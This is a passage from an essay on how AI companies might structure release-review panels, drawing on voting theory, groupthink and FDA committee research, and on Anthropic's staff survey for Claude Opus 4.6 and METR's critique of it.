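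The five-person panel does much better. Under a simple majority, the company makes an error only when at least three reviewers are wrong about a model, which happens 5.8% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.34. When four of the five must favour release, the company releases only 0.7% of the dangerous models but holds back 26% of the safe ones, and the expected loss is 0.28. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false releases, but it holds back 67% of safe models and raises the expected loss to 0.64.

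The ranking changes with how many times worse a false release is than a false hold. The table gives the expected loss per model for several values of this ratio.

| Rule | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 | Ratio 10,000 | Ratio 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.29 | 1.19 | 10.19 | 100.19 | 1,000.19 |
| Three of five | 0.08 | 0.34 | 2.95 | 29.02 | 289.66 |
| Four of five | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 33.85 |
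| Five of five | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Never release | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The odds that a model is safe explain the pattern. The earlier comparison of expected losses favours release when these odds exceed the cost ratio. Before anyone votes, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A reviewer approves 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so each favourable vote multiplies the odds by four and each unfavourable vote divides them by four. In a three-to-two vote for release, all but one favourable vote cancel out, so the odds rise to 76 to 1. After a four-to-one vote they are 1,216 to 1, and after a unanimous vote 19,456 to 1.

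When releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as harmful as holding back a safe one, the company should release a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 100 to 1. Three approvals out of five give odds of 76 to 1 and four give 1,216 to 1, so requiring four votes is better than requiring three. A single reviewer's approval also raises the odds only to 76 to 1, so the company should hold the model back whatever that reviewer thinks. A simple majority is the best rule when the ratio of harms is between about 5 and 76, four of five between 76 and 1,216, and unanimity between 1,216 and 19,456. At higher ratios, the company should never release a model on the strength of these five opinions. Sah and Stiglitz's condition for the best *k* gives the same boundaries between the voting rules, but they leave out the blanket hold because they assume that at least one of the rules is worth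 using.

In this example, a single reviewer could do as well as the panel if they were accurate enough. One who was wrong 10% of the time would reduce the expected loss to 0.60, well below that of a blanket hold. To match the panel's 0.28, the reviewer would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time, or less than a quarter as often as each panel member. Evidence is needed to establish whether such reviewers exist and whether a company could identify them.

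Sah and Stiglitz found that, when the two kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as reviewers become more accurate or more numerous. If each of the five reviewers were wrong only 10% of the time, three votes would be enough at a cost ratio of 100. With eleven reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time, the best rule requires seven votes, a smaller share than four of five.

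A chain of vetoes, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, accepts the same projects as a panel that must be unanimous, because a project needs approval at every level. In this example, five levels would hold back 67% of safe models. The chain does save work, since nobody further up has to evaluate a model once it has been rejected.

All these figures depend on independent errors. Suppose instead that one report in ten misleads all five reviewers. On the other reports, each reviewer errs independently one time in nine, so each is still wrong 20% of the time, but any two reviewers' errors now correlate at 0.44. The expected loss of the four-of-five rule rises from 0.28 to 0.68, and a simple majority is now slightly better, at 0.66. Requiring a fourth vote doesn't prevent an error that all five reviewers make, but it still adds false holds. The panel still does better than a blanket hold or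 a single reader, whose expected loss is 1.19, but by much less than before. A company in this position would gain more from a second, separately produced report than from a stricter vote.

### Reviewers who vote strategically

We have assumed so far that each reviewer votes according to their own reading of the evidence, but they may have a reason not to, even if all of them want only the best decision. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument in 1998 about juries that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that such a jury may convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority, and that enlarging the jury can make the problem worse.

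For AI releases, the equivalent case is a five-member panel that must be unanimous to release a model. Consider a reviewer who reads the evidence as unfavourable. Her vote matters only if the other four all favour release, because otherwise the company will hold the model back anyway. If they do, and each has voted honestly, the odds that the model is safe are 1,216 to 1, even counting her own unfavourable reading. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, she should vote for release. Each reviewer's power to block a dangerous model then fails as a safeguard, because a reviewer who sees the danger defers to favourable votes she has only assumed.

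If every reviewer reasoned in this way, everyone would always vote for release and the votes would carry no information, so no reviewer would have a reason to defer to the others. In the example, the reviewers reach an equilibrium (a pattern in which none of them would gain by changing their behaviour) when each one with an unfavourable reading votes for release about a quarter of the time. The company then releases about 1% of dangerous models, compared with 0.03% under honest voting, and holds back 56% of safe models instead of 67%. The total cost falls a little, from 0.64 to 0.58, because unanimity was too strict for this cost ratio and strategic voting partly corrects for that.

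Under the four-of-five rule, each reviewer in this example does best by voting honestly. Her vote matters only when the other four split three to one. An unfavourable reading then leaves the odds at 76 to 1, which supports a hold, and a favourable one raises them to 1,216 to 1, which supports release. Under a simple majority, her vote matters only when the others split two to two. Even a favourable reading then gives odds of only 76 to 1, which are too low to support release, so a strategic reviewer would sometimes vote for a hold against her own reading. A well-chosen rule therefore both lowers the expected loss and removes the reason to vote strategically.

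Sah and Stiglitz had argued that their results would survive strategic behaviour, but they allowed each member only to follow their own reading or to vote against it. They did not consider a member who ignores her reading, as the reviewer in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument does. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), by contrast, defends the unanimity rule on the grounds that real juries can declare a mistrial and can talk before they vote. With either feature, under fairly general conditions, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. An AI panel can have both features, since its members can discuss the case and a split panel can ask for more tests instead of blocking the model permanently.

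It is unclear how many reviewers would think this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters may be unable or unwilling to vote strategically, and may simply want to express an honest opinion. In a large electorate, voters can easily put honesty first because a single vote almost never decides the outcome. This argument is weaker for a panel of five. Under unanimity with honest voting, the other four reviewers all approve a safe model 41% of the time, so the fifth reviewer's vote often decides whether it is released.

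### Several developers who each decide alone

Even if one company chooses its voting rule well, another may release a similar model on its own judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem that arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all of them are unbiased and want what is best for the world, the step happens too often because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides.

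In their model, each actor's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four actors does so about 50% of the time. More generally, if each of *n* actors wrongly goes ahead with probability *e*, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If five developers each had the earlier reviewers' 20% error rate, at least one would wrongly release the model 67% of the time.

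Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. Adding people brings the average estimate closer to the truth but pushes the highest estimate further above it. One of their examples, none of which are about AI, is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 although many others could have done so and had not. Their model fits AI developers if one release is enough to make a dangerous ability widely available, which is most plausible when a developer publishes the weights. It fits less well if each developer can control access to its own model. Shared errors also reduce the chance of a false release, in contrast to what happens on a panel. If one report in ten misleads all five developers, as in the earlier variation, the chance that at least one of them makes a false release falls from 67% to 50%.

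The developers' errors may not stay independent either. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after a less careful developer releases a model, so the most optimistic developer's mistake could influence the others.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, but the error is the opposite one. If each of five people can stop a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and the chance of holding back a safe model is again 67%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A country that responded to reckless developers by giving several agencies a veto each would risk holding back safe models.

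As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor who could move alone should become less willing to do so. Actors can apply it by sharing evidence. Where that isn't possible, they can ask what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it, and proceed only if the answer is still positive. Like the strategic reviewer, they then consider only the case in which their own choice makes the difference. In one version of the model, a single actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero, but each of two actors should require at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1.

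The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection may be right about most past projects but not apply to the most dangerous ones. In the example with five decision-makers, suppose a false release is as bad as a false hold. The expected loss is then 0.03 if any one of the five may go ahead and 0.06 under a simple majority, so independent action is better. If a false release is 100 times as bad, the expected loss is 3.36 with independent action and 0.34 with a majority. People who broke with a consensus to publish a discovery or start a business mostly risked a failure that others could survive. How far their record applies to AI depends on how much worse a false release would be than a false hold.

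### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

The voting rules above count every reviewer equally, but a reviewer known to be more accurate should count for more. A favourable vote from a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time multiplies the odds of safety by 4. The factor is 9 for a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time and 19 for one who is wrong 5% of the time. The most accurate of these reviewers should therefore prevail over two who are wrong 20% of the time, whose combined factor is 16, but not over three, whose combined factor is 64. As before, the calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

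It is hard to know which experts are accurate. Reputation may be a poor guide, so the Delft mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests them. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer some questions whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. They give ranges as well as best guesses. They score well on calibration if the truth falls within their ranges about as often as they said it would, and on information if the ranges are narrow. The analysts multiply the two scores to set each expert's weight, which may be zero for someone with very poor calibration.

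Kallen and Cooke compared the method with simple averaging in two cases. For eight experts on atmospheric dispersion, equal weights gave a combined score of 0.13. Fixed weights based on performance raised this to 0.44, and performance weights that varied from question to question raised it to 1.0. For five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities, equal weights gave 0.02 and both kinds of performance weights gave 0.28.

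In the second case, the weighting method gave all the weight to the manager with the best test results, and this one person did better than the average of all five. That counts in favour of a single judge if somebody first tests several candidates and picks the best, but not if the judge is chosen by seniority.

Kallen and Cooke offered the two cases as illustrations. They scored the combinations on the same test questions they used to set the weights, which favours the weighted combinations. A fairer trial would set the weights on some questions and score the results on others. Kallen and Cooke also tried a statistical method meant to correct for the correlation between experts. It scored 0.003 on atmospheric dispersion, far worse than equal weights, and 0.03 on office rents, about the same as equal weights. These results suggest that a formula can't always correct for a correlation, even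 when it has been measured.

An AI company could test its reviewers fairly cheaply by asking them, before each evaluation, to predict how the model will score on a new test or whether outside testers will find a jailbreak within a month. The company would know the answers within weeks and could build up a record of each reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who predicts test scores well may still misjudge the chance of a catastrophe, and there are few or no past catastrophes to test anyone on. But if a reviewer is consistently overconfident about jailbreaks, the company has good reason to discount her confidence in the safeguards.

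### One official with five votes

None of these rules requires the reviewers to have the authority to decide. An official who collects five separate votes and releases a model only when at least four favour it will make the same decisions as a panel with a binding four-of-five rule. The official can also give more weight to reviewers with better records, or require all five votes when mistakenly releasing a model would do unusual harm. The reviewers and the official do not need to agree on how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with blocking a safe one, as long as the votes reflect how the reviewers read the evidence.

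To do this, the official needs the vote count. An official who learns only that a majority favoured release will put the odds of safety at about 309 to 1, an average over votes of three to two, four to one and five to none. Those odds are high enough to justify release at a cost ratio of 100, so the official will approve every model with a majority, including those with only three votes, which should have been held back. The expected cost will then be 0.34 instead of 0.28. At OpenAI, where the SAG's chair can settle the group's recommendation, the chief executive may not even learn whether a majority favoured release.

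## What discussion does to a panel's judgment

The voting rules above treat each reviewer's reading of the evidence as fixed. On most panels, though, members talk before they vote, and some change their minds. Discussion can help when one member corrects another's mistake or mentions a test the others overlooked. But it can also bring members into agreement without bringing them closer to the truth, and a five-to-nothing vote is then much weaker evidence than five independent votes would be.

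People often use "groupthink" for any way that discussion worsens a panel's judgment. The word comes from a specific theory, and the evidence for that theory is weaker than the evidence for several simpler problems also called groupthink.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it ten years later. He defined groupthink as occurring when the wish to agree in a close-knit group overrides the members' motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. The main condition is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is cut off from outside opinion, has members of similar background, lacks a methodical way of weighing evidence, or has a leader who promotes a favourite answer. Stress adds to the danger, especially if members have little hope of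 finding a better option than the leader's.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, overlooks the risks of the one it prefers, searches poorly for information and makes no plan for failure.

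One of Janis's cases was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba and were defeated within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, had opposed the plan in writing but said little against it in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had taken him aside and told him to stop pressing his objections. Janis treated Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship and Robert Kennedy's intervention as mindguarding. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations, re-examined the case using records released since Janis wrote. He argued that the president had been preoccupied with the political damage that cancelling the invasion would do. If so, the mistake was largely the president's, and a better discussion might not have prevented it.

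The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a more disputed example. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They warned that cold might stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred privately. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

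James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the official report on the Challenger disaster and found about twice as many that fitted Janis's theory of groupthink as contradicted it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). For years, engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after successful flights and, following the rules, had judged the damage an acceptable risk each time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before the launch, the engineers had little data and had to argue against a record of acceptance that they had helped to create. If Vaughan is right, a more open meeting would have done little good, because the error lay in what everyone present already regarded as normal. A panel that had cleared several AI models with slightly worrying results could go wrong in the same way, even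 if its members spoke freely.

Cases like these cannot test the theory well, because whoever analyses them knows the outcome and has usually picked a disaster. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tried to be more systematic. They had raters use a standard set of statements to describe how the groups in Janis's cases worked, drawing on other historians' accounts as well as his. The ratings broadly supported Janis's division between groupthink and careful decision-making. However, the symptoms of groupthink were predicted by faults in the group's structure and procedures, and not reliably by cohesion or stress.

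Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full groupthink model, which they thought was too deterministic and relied too much on studies of fiascos. Esser was more sympathetic in a 1998 review, but also found little evidence that cohesion harms a group's decisions. There was better evidence that groups tend to discuss fewer options when the leader announces a preference at the start.

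For a release panel, then, whether the chair speaks first probably matters more than whether the members like each other. The chair of OpenAI's SAG, who can settle the group's recommendation, would be especially likely to sway the others by speaking first.

### Facts that only one member knows

A panel can draw on more knowledge than any one member has, but only if its members discuss more than what they all already know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups do this by asking groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight points in his favour against four for each of the others.

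When every student received all the facts, 67% preferred candidate A before the discussion, and 83% of the groups chose him. Other groups had the same facts between them, but each student received all of A's weaknesses and only two of his eight strengths. Of these students, 25% preferred A beforehand and 61% preferred candidate B. The groups could have corrected this mistake by pooling what they knew, but discussion strengthened it, and 24% of them chose A while 71% chose B.

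Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups that had to pool their facts to find the best answer were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more shared facts than facts only one member had, a difference of about two standard deviations. The experimenters designed these tasks so that the shared facts were misleading. When the shared facts point to the right answer, a panel loses less by neglecting the others.

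Several things discourage members from sharing what only they know. A fact that nobody else recognises takes effort to explain, and the person who raises it risks looking foolish in front of other experts. Repeating a familiar fact tends to make a member look competent, because the others can confirm it.

This failure is a danger for AI panels whose members have done different work. A tester who saw a model behave strangely in a trial left out of the report might not mention it because it seemed minor. When members have all read only the same report, unshared facts are less of a problem, but the members are more likely to make the same errors.

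Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Experiments suggest that real disagreement works better. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision. As in Stasser and Titus's experiment, a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided did much better, even when all their initial preferences were wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensely. They did better still if one member already favoured the best candidate.

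Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared dissenters who really held a minority view with people who had been told to argue one. The real dissenters led their groups to produce more and better solutions. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker was told to make it. An appointed critic is probably still better than none, but a company would do better to choose reviewers who disagree about the case, which requires asking for their views before they meet.

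### Following earlier votes

Members who speak or vote in turn can also follow those who went before them. This is called herding, and it can happen even when everyone reasons carefully.

Suppose a panel of eleven, the standard size of an FDA drug committee, considers a model that is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each member is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and a false release is as bad as a false hold. The first two members vote for release. The third reads the evidence as unfavourable, but the two earlier votes outweigh her own reading, and the odds that the model is safe are still 4 to 1, so she votes for release. The fourth knows that she would have done so whatever her reading, so he learns nothing from her vote and faces the same calculation. So does every later member, and the panel votes unanimously for release based on only two members' readings of the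 evidence.

If the members vote in turn, all reason this way, and follow their own reading when the evidence is balanced, the panel makes the wrong choice 5.9% of the time. If they vote at once, it is wrong 1.2% of the time. Eleven people who vote in turn are about as accurate as five who vote at once.

FDA committees used to vote aloud, one member at a time. In 1999, when a committee was considering the painkiller Vioxx, the member the chair called on first admitted having hoped not to start on such a difficult question. On August 1, 2007, the agency switched to simultaneous voting because it feared that early votes would influence later ones. Members at first often voted by raising their hands, and later by pressing electronic buttons. They now say how they voted, and why, only after the count. The change gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether early votes had influenced later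 ones.

Newham and Midjord's *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021) analyzes 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs between 1996 and 2014. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 48% before 2007, when members voted in sequence and could hear earlier votes, to 29% afterward, when they could not see each other's choices. That drop alone does not prove herding, since the questions might have become harder. The paper therefore uses a model in which some members rely only on their own reading and others also take account of the votes they have heard. It uses the votes after 2007 to estimate how often experts agree when they cannot see each other's choices, and the exact order of the votes before 2007 to estimate how much more they agreed when they could.

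Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that this led members to vote against their own reading in about 9% of all votes cast in turn. That is far less herding than in the example above. Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, were more open to influence than regular ones (55% against 38%). An AI company that brings in outside specialists for a single review should therefore take particular care that they don't hear the regular members' votes first. Newham and Midjord also calculated from their model that simultaneous voting makes a committee more accurate, but they did not compare the votes with how the drugs turned out.

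Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, examined fewer votes but read the transcripts closely. In the two and a half years before the change, 45% of 38 votes were unanimous, compared with 36% of 83 votes afterwards. But non-unanimous majorities of at least 75% became more common, so the share of votes with at least 75% agreement barely changed (69% before and 71% after). It seems that one or two members who would once have gone along with the rest now voted against them, usually without changing the outcome. An official would need the full vote count to learn of their doubts.

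Urfalino and Costa were also less sure that hearing others' votes was the main problem. They found 15 cases in which a member switched sides during a vote or when the committee voted again. Ten came in a second vote on the painkiller Bextra, after some members had given unclear answers and another had complained about the number of abstentions. In the other five, the switch followed a colleague's remarks or a renewed discussion. Members heard arguments as well as votes, so some may have switched because a good argument persuaded them, which is the purpose of discussion.

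Another fault of voting aloud was that members could attach conditions to their votes. In February 2005 a committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market, but four of the 17 approved only with limits on the dose and the length of treatment. Without those four votes, the result would have been 13 to 15. After the reform, members had to choose yes, no or abstain, and abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes. A panel on an AI model would face the same problem whenever a member favoured release to a small group of testers but not to the public. The company could ask about restricted release as a separate question, so that no member has to vote yes with an unstated condition.

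### Whether the FDA's committees became more accurate

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, who study how organisations run, proposed another explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who expects to hear the others' votes and reasons before voting can be passive in the discussion. If everybody votes at once, the discussion is the only chance to learn what the others think before voting. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou examined the transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. Unanimity fell from about 45% of questions to 26%, or to 32% once they allowed for differences in the products, the questions and the committees' membership.

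They measured how widely a discussion ranged by placing each word as a point in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together, then calculating how spread out the points were. After 2007, discussions ranged more widely, members shared the speaking time more equally, and the share of questions put to named colleagues rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The wider discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity, and the rest was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

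That does not rule out herding. The remaining effect was nearly as large as the effect of wider discussion, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish moderate herding from none. A wider vocabulary is also an indirect sign that members are sharing what only they know. Still, the result suggests that a voting rule can change a discussion before anyone votes.

The committees may also have become more accurate. Of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, companies withdrew 6 of 70 from the earlier period and 5 of 145 from the later one for reasons of safety or efficacy. Among drugs that went on sale without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 14 of 43 from the earlier period and 6 of 68 from the later one eventually received one. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

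These figures are encouraging but not conclusive. The later drugs had spent less time on the market, and once Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically clear. Every committee changed its procedure on the same day, so there was no unchanged group for comparison, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same years. The share of these drugs that carried a boxed warning from the start also rose from 39% to 53%, perhaps because the committees spotted more dangers in time or because the FDA became more willing to require a warning at approval. Drugs that the FDA rejects rarely reach patients, so Chan and Markou could count false approvals but not false rejections.

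Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined the non-unanimous votes of a panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. If late voters were simply copying the others, they would have been more likely to join the majority. One possible explanation is that early speakers persuade the undecided, so by the time later speakers disagree, the others have made up their minds. A chair could easily vary the speaking order from question to question.

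### Talking one another into stronger views

Discussion can also make a group's view more extreme than the views its members started with, an effect called polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 2000 with about 3,000 people in more than 500 mock juries. Each person first judged alone how severely a company deserved punishment for injuring someone, and how much it should pay. The six members of each jury then discussed the case and agreed on a verdict. Juries whose members had favoured a severe punishment usually became more severe, and those whose members had favoured a mild one became milder. Discussion almost always raised the sum of money. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand.

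Part of the reason is that a group inclined one way will mostly hear arguments for that side. Panel members who come in thinking that a model is probably safe may leave more convinced than the evidence warrants, while a worried panel may wrongly hold back a safe model. The final vote doesn't show how far members' opinions have moved, so a company would also need to record those opinions before the meeting.

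People can influence each other even without exchanging arguments. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in a year, five times each. Only some students saw the others' estimates between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average became hardly any more accurate. They also became more confident. An official who took the narrower range as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

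Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that influence can improve a group's estimates. They placed 1,360 people in online networks, where each person could see some of the others' estimates and revise their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the average became more accurate, because people whose first estimates were good tended to change them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was good. This second result fits the evidence about leaders who announce a preference early.

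Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to answer factual questions alone, then discuss some of them in groups of five and agree on an answer. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. The groups did not talk to each other, so an error in one did not spread to the others. This suggests that a company with fifteen people reviewing an AI model might do better to split them into three panels of five and keep the panels apart until each has reached an estimate. The company would still have to give the panels different evidence to remove errors that come from a shared report.

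In these studies, people did best when they could learn from each other without one dominant person to follow. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is one of several procedures designed to allow this. Experts answer privately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and then revise their own. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked in the ordinary way, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

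However, removing conversation can make a group's estimates less accurate. In an experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues (1973), the most accurate groups were those whose members estimated alone, talked face to face, and then estimated alone again. Groups that exchanged only written estimates did worst. When people see each other's numbers without the reasons behind them, they can conform to the numbers but learn little from them, which may be why versions of Delphi differ so much in how well they work.

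The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines the two approaches. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate with a range. The experts then see all the estimates without names and discuss why they differ, while a facilitator makes sure they consider reasons on both sides. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these without requiring the experts to agree. The repliCATS project used a version of IDEA to predict which published findings in the social sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. In its validation study, the predictions were right for 84% of the findings. This result shows that the procedure can produce good forecasts, but not how much of the accuracy came from the discussion.

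IDEA would suit a release panel because it produces what an official needs: separate estimates, the reasons behind them, and a record of who changed their mind. It would be less useful for a decision needed within hours. It also depends on a neutral facilitator, who in an AI company would probably be an employee.

### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

Anthropic has used its own employees as a kind of panel. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 listed an "internal model use survey." By February 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6, such a survey had become its main evidence on one threshold, whether the model could automate AI research. Most of the tests for this ability had become too easy for the model. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

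Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold, but its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five had at first answered differently. The company contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It wrote that it would be more accurate to say so, and to report that the other fifteen people surveyed put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

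An appearance of unanimity is one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, but the employees were answering a survey, not sitting together in a meeting. METR also saw no reason to think that the follow-up had put them under strong pressure, though it had read only summaries. The clearer fault is that Anthropic questioned only the alarming answers. Such a check can only make the result more reassuring, even if everybody involved is honest. If a fifth of all the employees had misunderstood the question, whichever way they answered, about two of the eleven reassuring answers would also have been mistaken, and nobody would have found out. In Delphi and IDEA, by contrast, everyone gets the chance to revise.

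The five may also have known something the others did not. An employee who had watched the model complete a week's research unaided would have good reason to answer differently from one who had used it mainly to fix small errors. A follow-up could reveal such facts, but the other eleven could revise their answers in response only if the company shared those facts with them and asked them again.

METR also criticised the questions. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. An answer of "below 50%" is far too coarse when the capability could contribute to severe harm, because the highest acceptable chance of such harm may be as low as 1%. The survey's title and opening lines also stated that its purpose was to rule the threshold in or out, and one table covered abilities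 "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged employees towards a low estimate.

It is also unclear whether employees can judge the effect of AI on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR was especially doubtful of guesses about what a model might do with better tools when the people guessing had spent little time with the model. Polling more employees would not correct such an error if most of the staff shared it.

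METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, so METR's criticisms are stronger evidence than its agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down once it came to depend on a staff survey.

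METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option for very low probabilities or letting people give any percentage. Anthropic could go further with little extra work by running the poll in two rounds. Each employee would write down a probability and a reason, read everyone else's answers with the names removed, and answer again. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then see both sets of answers before deciding. For Opus 4.6, they would have seen from the first set that 5 of the 16 people had not chosen the reassuring answer, and why.

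## Groups and individuals tested on the same task

Anthropic polled 16 employees, but the poll could not show whether the company would have done better to ask only one of them. To find that out, researchers have to give groups and individuals the same task and score both.

The result depends on which individual a study compares the group with. A group can fairly easily beat its average member, but beating its best member is harder, partly because whoever comes top has usually had some luck. If five people are equally skilled and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 12 points above the average. A company that appoints an official has to choose before seeing who comes top, so it would learn most from studies that compare a group with the person it would have picked in advance, but few studies make that comparison.

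### Committees that set interest rates

Central banking is the closest everyday parallel to the choice between an official and a committee. In May 1997 the British government moved decisions on interest rates from a single minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, to a committee at the Bank of England. A 1999 survey found that 79 of 88 central banks used a committee of some kind. That doesn't prove committees decide better, and nobody can rerun a real economy with one person in charge, so economists have tested the question in simulated economies.

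In *Are two heads better than one?*, Blinder and Morgan (2005) had Princeton students manage a simple simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment and inflation on target. At some point in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell. The players had to notice the change amid random fluctuations and move the interest rate in the right direction. The same students played alone and in groups of five, so the groups' results could not be due to having better players. Groups scored an average of 88.3 out of 100, and individuals scored 85.3.

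A companion experiment was closer to a release decision. Students watched a computer draw coloured balls from an urn and had to decide whether the urn had become mostly red or mostly blue. They earned 60 points for a correct answer but lost one for each extra draw after the change, a tradeoff like the one a company faces when it delays a release to gather more evidence. Individuals were wrong about 16% of the time and groups about 11%. The members of a group all watched the same draws, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. If they had been, a majority of five such people would have been wrong only 3% of the time.

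In both experiments, groups waited for about as much evidence as individuals did before acting, although Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, had expected groups to be slower. He and Morgan did not time the discussions, which must have taken longer than thinking alone. For an AI company, waiting for more evidence could mean weeks of further testing, while a longer discussion might take an afternoon.

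Whether a group decided by majority or had to be unanimous also made no difference to the scores. This is surprising, since in theory a unanimity rule should block far more decisions. But the students could talk to each other, and once three or four of them agreed, the others usually went along with them.

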